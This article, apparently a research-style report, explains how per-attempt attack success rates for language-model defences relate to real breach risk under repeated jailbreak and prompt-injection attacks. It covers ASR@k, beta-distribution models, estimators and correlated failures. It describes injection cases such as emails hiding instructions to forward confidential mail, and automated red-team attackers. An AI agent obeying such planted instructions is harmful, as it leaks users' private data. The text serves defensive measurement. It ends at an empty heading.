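# From attack success rates to breach risk: what per-attempt AI defence scores say about systems under repeated attack

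## What a defence score measures and what a system's operator needs to know

Some people try to make large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, misbehave. Developers test their defences against such attacks and usually publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks in the test that worked. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has an attack success rate of 1%. A system's operators want to know how many attacks will succeed over a period of real use, and they cannot work that out from the published rate alone.

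Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email, summarises it and drafts replies. The vendor advertises a defence that stops 99% of attacks. The company's security manager wants to know whether an outsider will get hold of private messages next month and, if so, how often. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described an attack of this kind, in which a user asks the assistant to answer some meeting requests and one of the emails contains instructions, invisible to the user, to forward confidential mail to an outside address. Anthropic had by then brought the success rate of its own test attacker against a browser assistant down to 1.4%, and commented that even a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison was blunter about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, writing that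 in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Neither remark is enough for the manager to estimate how often private messages will leak next month.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets a model to do what it is meant to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker starts with a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website, and alters the wording or the model's settings to get an answer. The people harmed are usually outside the conversation, such as those who later visit the phishing site. The attacker sees a refusal at once and can retry within seconds, or use a script to retry thousands of times, until the provider notices and closes the account.

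In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can act, for example by sending messages or running code) will read, such as an email or a web page. The instructions make the agent act in ways that harm its own user. Retrying is harder here, because the sender of a malicious email often learns nothing from a failure, and each new email is another chance to be noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that real attackers typically do not know the details of the system they are targeting. A public challenge gives some support to the view that retrying is hard. Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant and extract a secret from it, and Willison (2026) reported that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email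 on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval recounts that around the 500th email the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise. Google suspended the account because of the volume of mail.

But an attacker who cannot easily retry on one victim can try others. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and, if it works, compromise every agent that summarises it. Attackers can also practise on one model before attacking another. For its browser tests, Anthropic took attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they still succeeded against newer models running without extra safeguards.

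### Attacker, system and judge

A test of either kind of attack has three parts, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a pipeline. An attacker turns a harmful request into an adversarial input, the model under attack responds, and a judge scores the response 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. Chance can enter at every step, since the attacker may vary the wording, the model may answer the same input differently, and some judges are models that may score the same response differently.

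Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes such a pipeline for an email assistant, an agent that can send and retrieve email. Google gives the agent an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker is a program that controls only that email and repeatedly rewrites it based on the agent's responses. Judging the result is simple because the attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address and fails if it only summarises the email. Google then measures the success rate over many different conversations that the attacker has not seen. Judging a jailbreak is harder because somebody has to decide whether a piece of text really gives harmful help.

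The resulting percentage measures the whole pipeline, and changing any part, including the system being tested, can change it substantially. For example, in its September 2026 tests, Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 with a filter that hands some cybersecurity-related requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On coding tasks, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but that figure mostly reflects Opus 4.8, which served 95% of the requests that got a valid response and accounted for every success. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks worked.

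In the same document, the choice of attacker affects the score even more. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied the attacking program, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions were tested against Claude Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios, with the same arrangement for handing requests to an older model and without the detectors that Anthropic adds in its products. The first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the second in 90.93%. Gray Swan had trained both on the test scenarios, an advantage few real attackers have, so Anthropic treats the higher figure as a stress test. It doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed in an ordinary office. Still, an operator who saw only the 2.68% figure could not have told from it that a stronger attacker would succeed so much more often.

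Judges can disagree just as widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another. Scores also depend on which requests are chosen as goals. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. A model can score badly for answering such questions even though there is little wrong with doing so. Feng and colleagues rightly caution that their own estimates are properties of the chosen requests under a specified pipeline, not universal constants.

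### Counting attempts and counting goals

Even with the pipeline fixed, testers can count successful attacks in two ways, by attempt or by goal. An attempt is one adversarial input and the system's response to it. A goal, which some developers call a scenario, is one harmful outcome that an attacker wants in one setting. A test contains many goals, and the tester attacks each goal one or more times. The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. Success within *k* attempts, written ASR@*k*, is the share of goals on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

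Here is an invented test of the email assistant, with five goals and ten attempts at each.

| Goal | Attempts that succeeded | Successes out of 10 | Success within 1? | Within 5? | Within 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward last month's messages | none | 0 | no | no | no |
| Send out a passport number | 6th | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Delete the mailbox | none | 0 | no | no | no |
| Approve a false invoice | 9th | 1 | no | no | yes |
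| Put a bad link in a reply | 2nd, 5th, 8th | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| **All goals** | | **5 of 50** | **0 of 5** | **1 of 5** | **3 of 5** |

The attempt-level success rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. ASR@10 is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A vendor could say this assistant blocks 90% of attacks, yet an attacker with ten tries per goal would still reach most of the goals. ASR@1 is 0%, partly by luck, because with so few goals, one try at each can easily fail every time. Over many repetitions, with an attacker who does not improve, ASR@1 would average near the attempt-level rate of 10%.

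The attempt-level rate doesn't determine ASR@10 either. If all five successes had been on the bad link, ASR@10 would be only 20%. If there had been one success on each goal, it would be 100%. The attempt-level rate would be 10% in both cases. The cases differ in their per-goal success probabilities, the chance that a single attempt succeeds on one particular goal. Some goals may be nearly hopeless for the attacker and others easy, and an average over all attempts doesn't show which ones are easy.

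Real tests show the same gap. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with the model thinking before it answered and without added safeguards. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

Published figures do not always make clear which count they use. In jailbreak research, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an "attack success rate" is normally a share of goals rather than attacks, and papers often leave the exact calculation vague. The 1.4% that Anthropic published for its browser assistant is a share of attacks. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, so the figure does not show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded.

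In the 2010s, research on attacks against machine learning focused mainly on image classifiers. It usually measured the share of test images that a program still labelled correctly after an attacker had slightly altered the pixels. When language models became the target, researchers drew up fixed lists of harmful requests, including AdvBench in 2023 and HarmBench and JailbreakBench in 2024, and reported the share of requests for which an attack worked. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues showed that this share rises steeply when the attacker can try many random variations of each request, a method they called best-of-N jailbreaking. Some researchers and developers then began to report results for several numbers of attempts. The tests have also grown larger. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands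 of attempts against two Claude models, with a second round of judging for every apparent success.

### What the operator needs

None of these rates measures the risk of breaches next month, which is the security manager's concern. A breach is an attempt that achieves the attacker's goal on a system in use. The manager could ask for either of two numbers. Expected breaches are the average number of breaches over a stated period and attack volume. This number suits harms that add up, such as small frauds that the company refunds one by one. Breach probability is the chance of at least one breach over that period and volume. It matters where a single leak causes most of the damage, as with the terms of an unannounced merger.

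Suppose 300 malicious emails arrive next month and each has a 1% chance of working. The expected number of breaches is 3. If the emails succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A breach within the month can therefore be very likely even when a defence blocks 99% of attacks.

The manager had to get the figure of 300 from somewhere else, though, because a defence score doesn't measure attack volume. The tester decides how many attacks to run, so 8,000 attempts in a laboratory don't show whether an office will receive three malicious emails or thirty thousand. With the same 1% chance of a breach per email, three emails would mean 0.03 expected breaches and thirty thousand would mean 300.

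The score also leaves out how often attackers retry against the same target. The 300 emails might have gone to 300 different employees, or all to the finance director. In the July tests, Anthropic put the chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, on a benchmark of attacks that had already worked well across several models. Which figure is closer to the operator's risk depends on how long attackers persist and how soon someone stops them.

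The 1% rate also holds only if attackers keep behaving as they did in the test. Many tests are static and replay a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that these tests can give "a false sense of security" because a model may resist familiar attacks and fall to new ones. Real attackers can drop what fails and reuse what works, so a rate that was accurate in the first week may be far too low by the fourth. It may also be too high if the operator has since fixed the weakness.

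Correlated failure, in which failures happen together because they share a cause, is the hardest of the four to see in a percentage. Suppose the 300 emails are copies of one text, which has a 1% chance of fooling the assistant in every inbox and otherwise fools it in none. The expected number of breaches is still 3, but the probability of at least one breach in a month falls from about 95% to 1%. If a breach does happen, all 300 inboxes leak.

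## The mathematics of repeated attempts

### Expected breaches

The security manager can calculate the expected number of breaches by adding the success probabilities of all the attempts. If 200 of next month's malicious emails each have a 0.5% chance of working and another 100 each have a 2% chance, the expected number of breaches is 1 + 2 = 3. This sum is correct even if the attempts depend on one another. If each attempt scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, its average score is its success probability, and the number of breaches is the total of the scores. The average of a total always equals the total of the averages, even when the scores rise and fall together. This is why 300 copies of one email and 300 unrelated emails, at 1% each, both gave 3 expected breaches.

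A test's per-attempt success rate can stand in for these probabilities only if real attackers are about as capable as the test attacker and spread their attempts over similar goals in similar proportions.

Breach probability is harder to calculate because it depends on how the attempts are related. Without knowing that, the manager can say only that the breach probability is at least the largest single success probability and at most the sum of all the success probabilities, capped at 100%. For three emails with a 1% chance of success each, it is between 1% and 3%, which may be precise enough for the manager. For 300 such emails, it is between 1% and 100%, and narrowing that range requires assumptions.

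### Identical, independent attempts

The usual calculation starts with an attacker who makes *k* attempts at one goal, each with the same success probability *p*. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With *p* at 1%, this gives a 9.6% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99.99% after 1,000. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. While *k* times *p* is well below 1, the risk is roughly *k* times *p*, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it. After that the risk grows more slowly, because more of the additional successes come after the attacker has already succeeded.

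The formula assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success and that attempts are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. Both assumptions are reasonable for an attacker who keeps drawing random variations of a single request and learns nothing from the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 harmful requests that Hughes and colleagues had used for best-of-N jailbreaking, and found that the failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. This is probably weaker support than it seems, because the usual ways of computing such a curve from a count of successes produce a nearly exponential shape anyway. Neither assumption suits an attacker who changes tactics after each failure, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k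 Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes such attackers from its analysis.

The *p* in the formula also includes the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. In a test with 1,000 attempts per goal, it will record at least one false success on about 63% of the goals, even if the model never produces a harmful response. Errors of this size are plausible. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports an audit of responses from a small open model in which people agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks flagged by one automated judge and 79% of those flagged by a stricter one. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) guard against chance verdicts by counting a jailbreak only if all *k* verdicts on it are "harmful". Raising *k* from 1 to 10 cut the success rates in their tests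 by 12 to 24 percentage points. Their measure falls as *k* rises, whereas ASR@*k* can only rise, so a reader who sees a success rate "at 10" needs to know whether a success required any one of the ten verdicts to be "harmful" or all of them.

### When goals differ in difficulty

Suppose half the goals in a test are impossible for the attacker, and each attempt at any of the others has a 2% chance of success. The average success probability is still 1%. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has achieved 87% of the easier ones and none of the others, so ASR@100 is 43%. Using the 1% average in the formula gives 63%. After 1,000 attempts, the formula predicts success on nearly every goal, but the true figure has levelled off at 50%.

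The formula errs in the same direction for any mixture of goals. The chance that *k* attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of *p*: plotted as a curve, it bends upwards. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, implies that the average of (1 − p)^k over the goals is at least as large as (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the average success probability. More goals therefore survive than the formula predicts, and

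ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k.

The two sides are equal when *k* is 1 or when every goal is equally hard. Otherwise ASR@*k* is lower, because the attacker makes many attempts at easy goals it has already achieved and many others at goals it hardly ever achieves.

The formula therefore gives an upper bound on ASR@*k* for an attacker who tries every goal equally often and does not learn. The risk for a particular goal can exceed that bound. In the example, a company whose mailbox was one of the easier goals would face an 87% chance of a breach after 100 attempts, and an attacker who can choose among goals will look for the easier ones.

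Calculating ASR@*k* for a realistic mixture requires describing how the success probabilities vary. Researchers often use the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* is below 1, the curve rises steeply as the probability approaches zero, which describes a test with many very hard goals. Levi (2024) used the beta distribution in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* to describe models' repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and Feng and colleagues used it for jailbreaks.

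The derivation is short. Under a beta distribution, the relative frequency of goals with success probability *p* is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). Multiplying this by the chance of *k* failures, (1 − p)^k, simply turns *b* into *b* + *k*. The result is another curve of the same family, so its area is known, and the average chance that *k* attempts all fail comes out as

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)].

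Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large *k*, the second bracket is very close to k^(−a), which leaves

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × k^(−a).

Setting *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9 again gives a mean of 1%. About half the goals then have a success probability below one in 10,000, and a third are below one in a million. About one goal in forty has a success probability above 10%. The table compares this test with the two simpler ones.

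| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 1% | Half at 2%, half impossible | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

These figures come from the exact expression. The approximation gives 21.0% instead of 21.7% at 100 attempts and matches the exact result to one decimal place at 1,000.

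A vendor could describe all three systems as blocking 99% of attacks. With 1,000 goals and 100 attempts at each, every system has 1,000 expected successes, but they fall on about 634 goals in the first system and 217 in the last. The three are equally bad if every success does the same damage, but if only the first success on a goal does damage, the first system is about three times as bad as the last.

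The slowdown in the last column occurs because each failed attempt is evidence that the goal is hard. Feng and colleagues use the fact that, after *s* successes in *n* attempts at a goal, the distribution for that goal is still a beta distribution, with *a* + *s* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *s* in place of *b*. The first attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance for the next attempt is 0.1/110, or about 0.09%. If the first attempt succeeds, the chance for the second is 1.1/11, or 10%. An operator who has just seen one success should therefore expect further attempts on the same goal to work far more often than the average suggests, even though the system hasn't changed.

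### Why the average follows a power law

In the beta formula, the share of goals not yet achieved after *k* attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). This pattern, called a power law, is a much slower decline than the exponential (1 − p)^k. Researchers saw power laws in data before they could explain them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted them to repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and Hughes and colleagues fitted them to jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that it is odd for the average failure rate over goals to follow a power law if each goal's failure rate falls exponentially.

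The average failure rate across goals can fall slowly, even though each goal's own failure rate falls exponentially, because some goals are very hard to achieve. After *k* attempts, the attacker has almost certainly achieved each goal whose per-attempt success probability is well above 1/*k*, but has not achieved most of those well below 1/*k*. The share of goals not yet achieved is therefore roughly the share whose success probability is below 1/*k*. If that share shrinks slowly as *k* grows, so does the average failure rate.

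Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of goals near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−a) when *k* is large. Under mild technical conditions, the converse also holds. (They state the result for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once attacks have succeeded on most goals.) The beta distribution has a density of this form. The distribution of easier goals affects the early part of the curve but not the exponent.

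To halve the share of goals that remain unbroken, the attacker must multiply the number of attempts by 2^(1/a), where *a* is the exponent. That means twice as many attempts with an exponent of 1, four times as many with 0.5, and about a thousand times as many with 0.1. A small exponent helps the defender because it means that many goals are close to unbreakable by this method. The formula in Feng and colleagues' paper implies that risk grows slowly when the exponent is small, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, an attacker would need about 9,700 attempts per goal to reach half the goals and about 95 billion to reach 90% of them.

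An attack method that does better on the first attempt can fall behind one with a larger exponent as the number of attempts grows. In one comparison of two methods, Feng and colleagues found that the ranking had reversed by the fifteenth attempt.

Not every test yields a power law. If no goal's success probability is close to zero, the average failure rate falls exponentially or nearly so, as it does for a single goal. Schaeffer and colleagues give this explanation for one exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 8B. Every request in the test eventually worked on this model, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Some goals, however, may be impossible, for example because a filter blocks every relevant response. Feng and colleagues allow for this by giving a share π of the goals a success probability of exactly zero. ASR@*k* then levels off at 1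 − π, however long the attacker continues.

Biroli raises a more basic objection, that the exponent is not constant. He ran up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on small open models and measured the slope of the failure curve as the attempts increased. The slope rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, and showed no sign of levelling off. In his model, the logarithms of the per-goal success probabilities follow a bell curve, which makes extremely hard goals rarer than under any beta distribution. Under that model, a forecast with a fixed exponent fitted to the first hundred attempts would predict too few successes in the long run. Most of his attacks added random noise directly to the model's internal representation of the request, which a customer of a commercial chatbot cannot do. He found the same structure when he varied the text instead,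 but only in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The exponent may not drift the same way in larger models, but his results are a good reason not to treat a fitted exponent as a property of a system.

Biroli also points out that in any finite test, a power law can hold only over a middle range of attempts. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to reach even the hardest goal, the average failure rate is essentially that goal's own failure rate divided by the number of goals, and it falls exponentially. Biroli's curves turned exponential later when he included more requests, which suggests that the turn comes from the size of the test. Other researchers had reported such a turn at high attempt counts as a feature of the models.

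A curve of ASR@*k* alone doesn't show that goals differ in difficulty. Levi obtained a similar curve with equally hard goals by assuming that later attempts increasingly repeat earlier ones. *k* attempts then count as only 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones, where κ measures how quickly attempts become redundant. With κ at 0.5, 100 attempts count as about 19, and a 1% success probability gives an ASR@100 of 17% instead of 63%. This model and the one in which goals differ in difficulty both matched published curves for mathematics and coding problems well. The difference matters to an operator because an attacker can overcome redundancy by varying the attacks more, but can do little about goals that are hard for every attack. Telling the two models apart requires results for each goal, and preferably each attempt, which published tests seldom include.

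### Estimating the curve from a test

Suppose a tester has made *n* attempts at each goal and wants ASR@*k* for some smaller *k*. Looking only at the first *k* attempts wastes data and leaves a lot to luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, solved the problem for programming tests, where success within *k* attempts goes by the name pass@*k*. Any *k* of the *n* attempts are as good a sample as the first *k*, so their estimator averages over all possible choices. If *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded, the chance that a random choice of *k* contains no success is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The estimate for the goal is

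1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and averaging it over the goals gives ASR@*k*. It is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the test it would be right on average.

The invented test of the email assistant in the previous section had five goals, with 0, 1, 0, 1 and 3 successes in ten attempts each. Counting only the first five attempts gave an ASR@5 of 20%. The estimator gives 50% for a goal with one success, because half of all choices of five attempts include the successful one, and 92% for the goal with three. The average over the five goals is 38%, which is nearly twice the first figure and depends much less on the order of the successes.

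The *n* attempts must be independent and aimed at the same goal. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises programming studies that use the number of checks run on a single program as *n*. Pooling attempts at different goals would be the equivalent mistake in an attack test. Treating the email test as 50 attempts with five successes would give an ASR@10 of 69%, although the attacker reached only 60% of the goals.

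Estimates also become less certain as *k* approaches *n*. Kazdan and colleagues give the variance at *k* = 1 and *k* = *n*. For a single goal with a 1% success probability and 100 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point for ASR@1 and 48 points for ASR@100, because at *k* = *n* the estimate depends only on whether any attempt succeeded. Averaging over 159 such goals reduces the 48 points to about 4. A test can therefore measure ASR@100 more precisely by using more goals or well over 100 attempts at each.

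The estimator is undefined when *k* exceeds *n*, because it would require choosing, for example, 1,000 attempts from 100. Putting each goal's observed success rate, *c*/*n*, into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result for any *k*, but that result is too low on average because Jensen's inequality also applies to the random error in the observed rate. In the email test, this method gives an ASR@10 of 45%, but the attacker reached 60% of the goals in ten attempts.

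The worst errors come from goals with no observed successes. Their observed rate is zero, so the method predicts that attacks on them will never succeed. Its forecast at any *k* can't exceed the share of goals with at least one observed success. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, about 78% of the goals would show no success in 100 attempts, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts would stay below about 22%. The true figure is 37%. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000 in real jailbreak tests, this method missed by 12 percentage points on average.

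Another common approach is to draw a straight line through the estimates for small *k* on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression treats these estimates as independent and equally reliable, when they all come from the same attempts and have different margins of error. In their tests, some of the extended lines rose above a 100% success rate. The slope at small *k* may also be wrong for large *k* if a large group of fairly easy goals dominates at first and a small group of very hard ones dominates later.

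Both Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues prefer to estimate the distribution of the success probabilities first. They choose the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed counts of successes most likely. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low success probability, without forcing the estimate to zero. With a version of this method, Feng and colleagues reduced their average error from 12 points to 1.7. Kazdan and colleagues also change how the tester spends attempts, always choosing the goal with the fewest successes so far, because attempts on easy goals add little information about the long run. An idealised calculation in their paper implies that, for a forecast of ASR@1000, further attempts are most useful on goals with a success probability of about one in 2,000.

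Even a good fit cannot distinguish a goal that attackers achieve once in a million attempts from one they never achieve. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that well-trained models may produce unsafe outputs about that rarely, so none appear in tests of ordinary size. With ten attempts, the chance of observing a one-in-a-million event is about one in 100,000. A beta distribution implies that attackers eventually achieve every goal, while a model with impossible goals implies that they never achieve some of them. The two can make very similar predictions for the first hundred attempts but different ones for the millionth.

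### When no attack succeeds

Vendors sometimes report a test in which every attack failed, but the success probability could still be above zero. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. This is the highest success probability still reasonably compatible with the result. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. For more than about 30 attempts, the limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

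In the September tests described in the previous section, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks on them succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/369, or about 0.8%. If the security manager applies that rate to 300 emails, the expected number of breaches is 2.4 and the chance of at least one is about 91%. The true risk may be far lower, but the 369 failures alone cannot rule out a risk this high.

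A test in which all *n* attempts fail is compatible with a 95% chance that at least one of the next *n* succeeds. To keep the upper limit on the breach probability below 5%, a tester needs about 58 attempts, all unsuccessful, for every attack the system will face. For 300 emails, that is roughly 17,500 attempts.

How the attempts are spread over goals also matters. Suppose a test makes 200 attempts at each of 40 goals and all of them fail. For those 40 goals, the rule of three limits the average success probability to 3/8,000, or about 0.04%. But the company's attackers may have other goals. If the 40 are a random sample of the goals that matter, the exact formula still allows for attackers to achieve up to about 7% of all such goals within 200 attempts each. More attempts at the same 40 goals would not lower that figure.

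The result also depends on whether the test would have detected a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises reviewers who find no reported harms to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks, the upper limit doubles. The rule also covers only attacks like those in the test. The public challenge with 6,000 failed emails would imply a limit of 0.05% only for emails like the ones its participants sent.

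### Hostile inputs in ordinary traffic

So far every input has been an attack, but in real use most inputs are harmless. An operator may know only the total volume and roughly what share is hostile. Feng and colleagues extend their model to this case in an appendix. Suppose *N* inputs arrive, each is hostile with probability *h*, and harmless inputs never cause a breach. The expected number of breaches is *N* × *h* × p̄ whether the hostile inputs are aimed at many goals or at one, but the breach probability differs between the two cases.

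If every hostile input is aimed at a goal drawn afresh at random, each input causes a breach with probability *h* × p̄, and the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − h × p̄)^N.

Only the average difficulty of the goals now matters, because attempts are distributed among them at random. The appendix version of this formula leaves out *h*, so it is correct only when all the traffic is hostile.

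If all the hostile inputs are instead aimed at one randomly drawn goal, the attacker may have drawn a very hard one, and repetition will not help much. The breach probability is then the average of 1 − (1 − h × p)^N over the distribution of *p*. With a beta distribution and a large number of hostile inputs, it is approximately

1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × (h × N)^(−a).

This is the earlier result for ASR@*k*, with the expected number of hostile inputs, *h* × *N*, in place of *k*.

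Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 emails, of which one in 1,000 is hostile, and success probabilities across goals follow the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. There are then about 100 hostile emails and one expected breach, whether attackers try a new goal with each email or the same goal every time. The chance of at least one breach is 63% with a new goal for every email and 22% with a single goal. The expected number is still one with a single goal because a first breach is likely to be followed by several more. Real traffic will usually fall between these cases. If ten attackers each choose a goal at random and send ten emails, for example, the chance is about 51%. An operator can therefore calculate expected breaches from the hostile share and the average success probability, but must also know how attackers divide their attempts among goals to calculate the chance of at least one breach.

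## Failures that happen together

Breaches often share a cause. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several components at once, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. For AI systems, the cause may be one text that reaches hundreds of inboxes, a kind of attack that every safeguard in a system misses, or a weakness in a model that thousands of companies use. Copies of one attack make breaches arrive in clusters without changing their expected number, while safeguards that miss the same attacks increase that number.

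### Copies of one attack

The earlier example of 300 copies of one email was an extreme case. Suppose instead that the company receives 1,000 hostile emails a month, each with a 0.2% chance of working, but attackers send ten templates 100 times each, and each template works either in every inbox or in none. The chance of any breach is then 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%, compared with 86% if all 1,000 emails were independent.

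| | 1,000 independent emails | 10 templates, 100 copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches in a month | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 86% | 2% |
| Average breaches in a month that has any | 2.3 | 101 |
| Standard deviation of the monthly number | 1.4 | 14 |
| Chance of a year without a breach | practically zero | 79% |

With independent emails, more than five breaches would occur in fewer than 2% of months, so a small team could investigate each one. With templates, the company would wait four years on average for its first bad month, which would bring about 100 breaches. It would therefore need spare capacity, insurance or a quick way to switch the assistant off.

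Fast detection also helps far more against templates. If the team notices the fifth successful copy and blocks the text, it prevents the other 95 breaches, and the expected number of breaches falls from 2 a month to about 0.1. Blocking one of 1,000 unrelated emails doesn't stop the others. Detection only helps against templates if the copies arrive slowly enough for someone to react.

A clean record is weaker evidence when attackers reuse templates. If all 12,000 attack emails in a year fail and the manager counts each as an independent test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.025% on the success rate. But if the attackers used only ten new templates a month, the manager may have just 120 independent tests, and the limit is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher.

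Real templates will often work in some inboxes and fail in others. If one template in 100 works at all, and each of those works in a fifth of inboxes, each email still has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one breach in a month is then about 10%, and a month with any breaches has about 20 of them.

Repetition can also inflate the collections of attacks that developers use for testing and training. Developers often run an automated attacker against an agent, keep all the prompt injections that work and retrain the agent to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a larger collection produces a more robust agent. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer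 succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attack methods absent from both copies' training. Two of the methods allowed about 250 attempts per task. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection on 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy on 27.5%.

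That is 19 tasks against 11, as Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model had no defence. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two separate samples of 40 about one time in ten. The researchers made three more comparisons, with a different model, a different training method or both. The larger collection gave the worse result in two and the better result in one, but the differences were only one or two tasks. The evidence that more attacks made the agent easier to hijack therefore rests mostly on one comparison. It is safer to conclude that thousands of additional attacks brought no clear benefit.

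He and colleagues suggest that the attack programs kept reusing a few strategies. Both programs encouraged variety, but they rewarded differences in wording, which an attacker can produce without changing its approach. To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then grouped the descriptions into a set of recurring strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained a family of attacks from outside the collection. The score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine rounds. When the researchers rewarded an attack program for finding unfamiliar strategies, the score reached about 0.60. A language model graded these explanations and all the outside attacks came from one family, so the exact scores matter less than the early levelling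 off. A vendor who tests an agent against 7,000 successful attacks may be covering only a few dozen different ones.

### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

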